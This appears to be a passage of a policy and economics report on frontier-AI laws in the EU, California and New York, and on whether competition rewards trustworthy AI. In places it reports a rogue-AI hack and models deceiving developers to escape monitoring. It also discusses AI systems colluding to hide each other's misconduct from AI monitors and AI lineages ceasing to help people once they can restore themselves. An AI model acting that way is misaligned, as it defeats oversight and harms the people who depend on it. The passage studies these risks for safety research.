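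The Act's other main set of duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the delay to complaints from industry and others, partly about the late publication of technical standards. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU gave the delay final approval in the summer.

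Late standards are a fair reason for delay, since a firm can't follow standards that don't exist yet. But the delay hurt firms that had prepared on time. They paid for compliance early and will compete for at least another 16 months with firms that waited, which gives careful firms more reason to wait next time.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, and they may not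 make materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

SB 53 lets each developer decide how careful its framework will be. If one developer promises that outside experts will test every model, another promises only to consider outside testing, and both skip it, only the first has violated its framework. The law therefore punishes broken promises more than carelessness, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Companies can also revise a promise if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company could lawfully drop a pledge like the one Anthropic abandoned in February.

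A developer that breaks its framework faces a fine of at most 1 million dollars per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A 5-million-dollar precaution would not be worthwhile just to avoid one such fine, even if detection were certain. A public case could do more damage by alarming customers and insurers. But the law keeps incident reports confidential, and the state's annual summary will be anonymous, so buyers won't learn from it which developers have had the most accidents.

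The law also did not cover the Hugging Face hack, an omission that its sponsor, Scott Wiener, has called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most incidents count under the law only if somebody is hurt or a catastrophe occurs. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk.

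Employees could reveal incidents that a company doesn't have to report, but SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed these protections. Older state law still protects other employees who report violations.

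New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments aligned it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. An apparently superseded version, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

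RAISE looks more like a gate than SB 53 does. The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers ownership and contact details, so a careless developer can file it as easily as a careful one. This section's penalty for not filing is 1,000 dollars a day, or 365,000 dollars a year, plus the unpaid share.

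New York is still building its capacity to enforce the law. The new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Does it require care as well as documents? | Maximum fine | Enforcement so far |
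|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, for models with systemic risk | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests, an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Yes, once the duties apply | The same | None yet |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only the care a developer has promised | $1 million per violation | No known fines |
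| RAISE | Takes effect in January 2027 | Only the care a developer has promised | $1 million, then $3 million | None yet |

No one seems to have measured yet whether these laws have made developers more careful. Large developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, as legislators acknowledged in the law, so counting frameworks would reveal little about its effect.

### Whether documents change conduct

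Critics of such laws can say that they reward whichever company has the best writers. An analysis by the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and as relying on transparency to ensure safety.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) add that a government may entrench bad rules if it regulates too early and leave people unprotected if it waits. Disclosure gives it evidence for better rules later. They also say California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

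This is a good argument for collecting documents first, but it holds only if somebody checks them. California took a step towards that in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI auditing and independent verification organisations. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) says that Connecticut and Virginia already had similar frameworks. A proposed successor to RAISE would go further and require audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

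As in Gujarat, much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone repeats their tests. A licence helps mainly if an auditor can lose it for passing a dangerous model.

### Do European rules spread?

A rule favours careful firms more if it applies in more places. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) considered two ways the EU's draft AI Act might spread. Companies might follow EU rules in products they sell elsewhere, or other governments might copy the rules. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected both for parts of the Act, and thought the first was especially likely for large American technology companies with high-risk systems.

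A company will sell one version of a product everywhere if a second version would cost more than it saves. If following EU rules in the rest of the world costs 20 million dollars a year and a separate European version costs 30 million, the company will follow them everywhere. The incentive to sell one version is strongest for precautions built into a model during training, because training a frontier model twice is extremely expensive. It is weaker for warning labels and privacy settings, which a developer can switch on or off by country at little cost.

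The postponement has delayed the main test of this forecast because it affects the high-risk systems that Siegmann and Anderljung had in mind. California has been the model for other American states. Singer and colleagues report that its SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Companies show some signs of responding to the EU. Gao reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, signed an EU code of practice on marking AI-generated content. But signing the code doesn't establish that OpenAI changed what it sells in other countries because of it. A June 2026 analysis by the think tank CEPS suggests, as one of several possible readings of current trends, that reputation and access to the EU market could gradually push developers of open models towards more responsible releases.

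### Leaving instead of complying

Developers can also respond to a rule by keeping a product out of the market. GovAI found that companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. It tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. Meta had the highest rate, delaying or withholding about 26 percent of its releases in the EU.

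Europeans seldom went long without access to the best model. The worst case was a 71-day wait for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although developers could build on the model from the start. GovAI found no delays to publicly released models in either market between January and May 2026. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act.

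These figures concern where companies sell, which is easier to observe than where they would have developed their models under different laws. A company can't escape the AI Act by moving its laboratory, because the Act also covers foreign providers that sell in the EU. It would have to give up its European customers, and the falling rate of delays suggests that few developers want to. A small country with similar rules would have less influence, because companies would lose fewer customers by leaving.

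### Rules that suit the largest companies

A compliance programme that costs $5 million a year takes 1 percent of a company's revenue if that revenue is $500 million, but only 0.01 percent if it is $50 billion. A strict rule can therefore protect a large careless firm from competition by a small careful one. SB 53's revenue threshold spares smaller developers the most demanding duties, though they must still report critical incidents and publish basic information about new frontier models. But a small company's model can do as much damage as a large one's, and the California legislature expects it may need further laws for smaller companies.

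Large companies in California mostly pressed for weaker rules, which they would not be expected to do if they wanted regulation mainly to keep out competitors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened its successor, SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, but the final version leaves out that power.

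After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI may have realised it had underestimated the danger. But a company that must spend more on safety after a scandal also has a commercial reason to want its rivals to spend more.

Even a company with a reputation for safety could promote a weak rule. Suppose it proposed a federal law that let the government block a model only by proving in court that a catastrophe was imminent. The government could rarely prove this, so *X* in the deterrence formula would be small. With a single federal law, developers would need only one set of procedures and could not escape the rules by leaving a state. But if that law replaced stricter state laws, careful firms could lose protection from careless rivals.

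Anthropic supported SB 53, and Amodei counts this among the company's commercially costly decisions. But the law mainly makes large developers publish and follow safety frameworks of their own design, and Anthropic already had one, so its support is weak evidence of how strict a rule it would accept. Stronger evidence would be support for a law that was expensive for Anthropic, such as one requiring every developer to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards were ready, as Anthropic says it did with Mythos. That would turn one company's value overhead into a cost that all its competitors shared, and would also stop Anthropic from changing its mind.

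### Governments that fear falling behind

Governments can be in the same position as the two developers in the earlier example. A government that cares mainly about its lead over a rival state will hesitate to impose any rule that might slow its own companies. WilmerHale reports that in late September 2026, while Newsom was deciding which AI bills to sign, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that relies on self-regulation.

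Fear of AI can lead a government to reconsider deregulation. According to the newsletter AI Central, the Trump administration began by dismantling federal oversight of AI and trying to block state laws. After Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April, the administration considered requiring AI models to be evaluated before release.

Rules about who may sell in a market don't have to put domestic companies at a disadvantage there, because foreign companies must follow them too. The disadvantage arises in export markets and in work for governments. California's legislators allowed for government work in SB 53, which excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A federal agency could therefore release a developer from a duty that still applies to its work for other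 customers, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that some agencies would want to.

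## Would the demand outlast human buyers?

Buyers, insurers and regulators can reward a careful AI developer today because people have money, courts and votes. If AI systems came to do most of the world's work and make most of its purchases, people would lose much of that influence. Trustworthiness might still be a competitive advantage, because AI systems would have reasons to trust one another, but people might not benefit from that trust.

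### Customers with less to spend

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well because they needed people. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of income. Consumers get most of their money from working. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on employing people will lose to competitors that use AI, and consumers will have less to spend and so less influence over what firms sell.

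The other selectors would weaken too. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages, so its regulators might tolerate more harm to them. Liability insurers would have less reason to demand care if the courts stopped protecting ordinary people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy and food. Suppose customers who care about a constraint, and can recognise it, make up 20 percent of a market. If the market grows tenfold and none of the new buyers care about the constraint, that share falls to 2 percent. The constraint in the first section needed 15 percent to break even, so a developer selling to everyone would drop it.

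The original customers still spend as much as before, however, so a specialist could keep serving them. It would have difficulty covering its fixed costs, since training a frontier model costs the same however few people buy it. Under absolute disempowerment, it would also lose its customers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume unhindered AI progress, which is unlikely because technology develops within a society that can obstruct it. This is a good reason to doubt any particular timetable, but a weaker one to doubt the direction of change, because Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend some of their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion.

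### What people could offer in return

Partner choice and reputation reward agents for treating useful partners well, but *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that people may not remain useful for long. Returning favours makes sense only while the other side has favours to give. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. AI systems far more capable than any human might likewise cooperate among themselves and exclude people.

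Hendrycks expects other sources of altruism to fail too, or even to backfire. Animals often help their relatives, but AI systems will resemble one another much more than they resemble us. Groups whose members cooperate can defeat groups whose members don't, but a group of AI systems gains nothing by including people who contribute nothing. Hendrycks has more hope for mechanisms that people design, such as training incentives, artificial consciences and institutions, but warns that each has flaws.

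Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized this case for resting on verbal arguments when a formal model would have been very useful. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) provides one for lineages of AI copies that share a model or training recipe. Each copy either helps people, which uses a fraction *c* of the resources that could have funded more copies, or puts all its resources into its own growth.

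In a fraction *p* of generations, a failure strikes the whole lineage at once, and its copies need somebody to restore them. People try to restore only the helpful copies, and judge a copy correctly with probability *a*. The lineage can also restore copies itself, with a capacity *R* relative to what people can do. If people offer nothing except restoration, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has a share

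$$f = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-a+R)}{2a-1}$$

of helpful copies, or none if the result is negative. Helping people works as insurance here, much as good conduct did in the earlier model by Brennan, Lo and Zhao. Suppose failures strike in 2 percent of generations and helping costs 5 percent of a copy's resources.

| How often people judge a copy correctly | The lineage's own capacity to restore copies | Helpful copies |
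|---|---|---|
| Always | None | 40% |
| 90% of the time | None | 28% |
| 75% of the time | None | 0% |
| Always | A quarter of people's capacity | 16% |
| Always | Half of people's capacity | 0% |

With these figures, a lineage's incentive to help people disappears once its capacity to restore itself reaches about 41 percent of theirs to restore it. People are still better at restoring it, but the lineage can manage well enough without them that earning their help is no longer worthwhile.

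People can do better by also rewarding help in normal times. If they judge correctly 90 percent of the time, a reward worth 6.25 percent of a copy's resources makes helping worthwhile for every copy. The reward must go mainly to copies that helped, because if an AI system makes humanity richer in general, its selfish competitors gain as much as it does, and selection doesn't favour it.

Lo and Zhao also show how this arrangement can decay. A growing AI population spreads people's limited capacity more thinly. Judging AI systems takes effort from those who do it but benefits everybody, so fewer and fewer people may bother. Even where some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from declining. That last result assumes that self-directed AI activity harms people, and that the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant.

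### Can good agents copy ruthless ones?

Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two disadvantages that are both called an alignment tax. The first is the extra work of giving an AI system good values, which better engineering could eliminate. The second comes from the values themselves. A system that refuses to lie loses whatever it could have gained by lying, even if its makers instilled the refusal with little effort.

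Good values might not be a competitive disadvantage if their holders could copy every successful strategy. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. An agent that wants to make everyone happy and an agent that wants only paper clips can gather resources in the same way, and differ only in what they eventually use them for.

Whether this works depends on whether acting on a value can be postponed. Suppose one agent reinvests everything and its wealth grows by 10 percent a year, while another spends a little on art and its wealth grows by 9 percent. If they start out equal, the second has 29 percent of their combined wealth after 100 years and about 1 percent after 500. The second agent never gets poorer, but Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, would still count this outcome as a disaster, because most of the world's resources end up serving nothing worthwhile.

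The second agent can avoid this by postponing the art. An agent that won't deceive anyone, or that must keep fragile human bodies alive, can't postpone those constraints, and they slow its growth every year. It could keep up only if being trusted added a percentage point to its annual growth.

Carlsmith lists other ways the assumption could fail. Agents that don't reflect may act faster than those that do, and some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. The most worrying case is an agent that values growth for its own sake. It would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which even an agent that valued only paper clips would consider wasteful.

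Coordination can't solve this. Two countries in an arms race have a reason to sign a treaty because both would prefer smaller arsenals, but an agent that wants only growth has no reason to sign, because it gets what it wants from the race. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, but he worries nearly as much about the limits as about competition, because they could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

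Bostrom reached a similar conclusion two decades earlier. A society could tax ruthlessly efficient agents and subsidise those whose lives contain things worth having, such as friendship and play. But a society that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so Bostrom thinks only a "singleton" could sustain the policy. A singleton is a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code. Ordinary demand wouldn't replace the subsidies, in Bostrom's view, partly because everyone who wants the subsidised agents to survive can leave others to pay for them.

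### The case that trust will always sell

The optimistic reply is that cooperation may attract almost any kind of agent. Systems with very different goals can all gain by trading, sharing information and dividing up work, and all of this is cheaper among agents that keep their word, because they spend less on guards, inspections and lawsuits. An honest agent saves a little on every deal, while a dishonest one gains only when it cheats.

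AI could strengthen several of the conditions that make honesty profitable. A system expected to operate for centuries should place a high value on future business. In the earlier example of a product that costs 10 dollars to make well, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the honesty premium from 44 cents to 4 cents, as long as customers always notice cheating. Copies of one model also share its dispositions, so a betrayal by one is evidence against all the others. If a million copies were at work, cheating once would put all their future business at risk for the gain from a single fraud.

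Constraints may also become more valuable as stakes rise. Suppose one agent fails its partners in 1 percent of deals and another in 0.1 percent. If a failure costs the partner 1,000 dollars, the more reliable agent is worth 9 dollars more per deal. If a failure costs a million dollars, it is worth 9,000 dollars more. If the reliable agent's values cost it 50 dollars per deal, they would lose money in the first market and be very profitable in the second. Higher stakes may also increase the temptation to cheat, but they raise the price that partners will pay for an agent that resists it.

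The best-known philosophical version of this argument is in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). When people each pursue only their own interest, the result is often worse for all of them than some alternative. Gauthier therefore thinks it rational to become a "constrained maximiser", someone who keeps agreements even when breaking them would benefit them more, but only with people disposed to do the same. As MacIntosh summarises it in *Two Gauthiers?*, this disposition brings the best outcome anyone can practically get from dealing with such people, and it is rational for those who have it to act on it. Frank's honest partners prosper for the same reason, although Frank relied on emotions that show in the face and Gauthier relies on reasoning.

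A standard objection is that whatever kept people from cooperating before an agreement will tempt them to break it afterwards. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces this objection to Jean Hampton's criticism of Hobbes. Many philosophers doubt that people can reason themselves out of the temptation. The objection is weaker for AI, because a developer may be able to train a disposition to keep agreements into a system, or build the system so that it can't break certain agreements.

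But Gauthier's argument gives an agent a reason to be moral only towards those who can benefit or harm it. Gauthier (2013) later proposed dividing the gains from cooperation to make the smallest share as large as possible, with each party's share measured as a proportion of the most it could gain. If one party could gain at most 10 and the other at most 100, a deal that gives them 6 and 60 is better under this rule than one that gives them 3 and 80, because the smallest share is 60 percent instead of 30. The rule helps weak partners, but it doesn't apply to anyone with nothing to contribute.

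People sometimes behave decently even when self-interest doesn't require it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains honour as an evolutionary shortcut. Natural selection had trouble producing people who kept promises only when their reputation was at stake, so it produced people who cared about promises. An AI system might not need the shortcut if it could reliably tell when a promise was no longer useful.

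An AI's training might still leave it with a broad concern for others, much as people protect some animals that will never repay them. But people treat most other animals badly, so such concern is unreliable. Carlsmith doubts that the cooperation that competition rewards amounts to love or friendship, and remarks that people aren't nice to the weak.

### When partners can inspect one another

Better inspection could either increase the demand for good values or remove it. Bostrom discusses the possibility that art, humour and play will survive as displays that require many resources, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can maintain. But lenders rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. Suppose a display uses 10 units of resources and earns its owner 12 in extra trust. It is worth keeping until an audit that uses 1 unit earns the same 12. The owner's net gain is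 then 11 with the audit rather than 2 with the display, so the display is no longer useful.

Buyers want honesty itself, whereas a lender values a borrower's expensive watch only as evidence of wealth. A lender who can read bank statements no longer needs that evidence. But a buyer who can detect lies cares even more about finding an honest seller, and can now pay for one with confidence. Inspection therefore raises demand for traits that protect the inspector and lowers it for traits that were only evidence of something else.

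Game theorists have studied the extreme case, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) credits Tennenholtz with first analysing this game, in 2004. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

```
If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
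Otherwise, defect.
```

In Frank's business venture, two copies of this program cooperate and earn 4 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the switcher earns at most 2, so neither player has a reason to switch. Cooperation is therefore stable even in a single encounter, without repeat business, reputation or any regard for the other player.

The program is also brittle, because it would defect against a copy of itself with one extra comment in the code. A more flexible program, called DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, though this looks circular because each cooperates only after proving that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative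 and uncooperative institution designs*, note that some programs of this kind give others a reason to cooperate and to be easy to read, without being exploitable themselves.

Real AI systems will seldom be so transparent. Even someone with a complete copy of a neural network can't easily tell what it will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies programs that act on partial information about each other, such as which family of models the other belongs to. In the paper's experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation to last, and more cooperation emerged when more successful programs spread.

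Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a danger. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and two systems that can trust each other completely may agree not to report each other's misconduct, like the burglars who knew they could rely on each other.

Outsiders gain nothing from this kind of trust. Suppose the venture pollutes a river unless each partner spends 1 to prevent it. A program with a clause requiring it to spend this earns 3 instead of 4. The other program can read the clause but cooperates on the same terms with or without it, because the river doesn't affect its payoff. So under perfect transparency, a program benefits from treating its partner well, but selection still favors programs without the clause that protects people downstream.

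### Contracts instead of character

Binding contracts can reduce the demand for values even between partners. Suppose an unprincipled agent's cheating would cost its partner an average of 20 dollars per deal. The partner would pay up to 20 dollars more for a principled agent, so values that cost 5 dollars per deal are profitable. Now suppose that a contract costing 1 dollar to write and enforce prevents 90 percent of the cheating. Dealing with the unprincipled agent then costs the partner only 3 dollars, 1 for the contract and 2 for the remaining losses. The partner would now pay at most 3 dollars more for a principled agent, so values that cost 5 dollars are no longer profitable.

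High stakes can reverse this again. If cheating would cost 2,000 dollars per deal on average, the contract still leaves losses of 200 dollars, and the principled agent is easily worth its extra 5 dollars. Contracts also work best for conduct that can be described in advance. An agent managing a power grid will meet situations that its contract doesn't cover, and its partners will then have to rely on its judgement. As contracts and inspections improve, the remaining demand for principled agents should come mostly from work that is both dangerous and hard to specify.

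### Making care a condition of the deal

People who can offer nothing might still be safe if somebody powerful insists on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. Bob's condition protects Rosko, who can't bargain for himself. An AI system that cared about people could set the same kind of condition when dealing with other AI systems.

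In the river example, let *x* be the share of agents that refuse to work with anyone who lacks the clause. An agent without the clause earns 4 from a partner who doesn't mind and 2 when a partner refuses, so it averages 4 − 2*x*. An agent with the clause earns 3 if everyone else accepts it. Including the clause is therefore more profitable once more than half of agents insist on it, even for an agent that doesn't care about the river.

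Below that level, agents that insist on the clause do worse than those that don't. If 20 percent of agents insist and nobody else has the clause, those that insist average 2.2 and the rest 3.6. They would need either a large head start or some other advantage to survive until they became the majority. People could provide the head start, since they currently decide which AI systems to train and deploy. Even a majority might not last, because once everyone includes the clause, an agent that has stopped insisting on it earns just as much as one that still does.

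Bostrom considers a more durable arrangement, in which advanced agents might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance in a way that others could verify. If rival alliances competed for members, some agents whose lives contain the things we value might negotiate a place in the one that eventually won. The other members could not expel them afterwards, however little they contributed, because no member could go back on its commitment.

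People would get the best terms in such a negotiation while AI systems still depended on them. Lo and Zhao find that helpfulness imposed through control gradually erodes once the control ends, unless people can still reward it. A commitment made now would therefore protect people later only if the systems' design or other powerful agents kept enforcing it after people no longer could.
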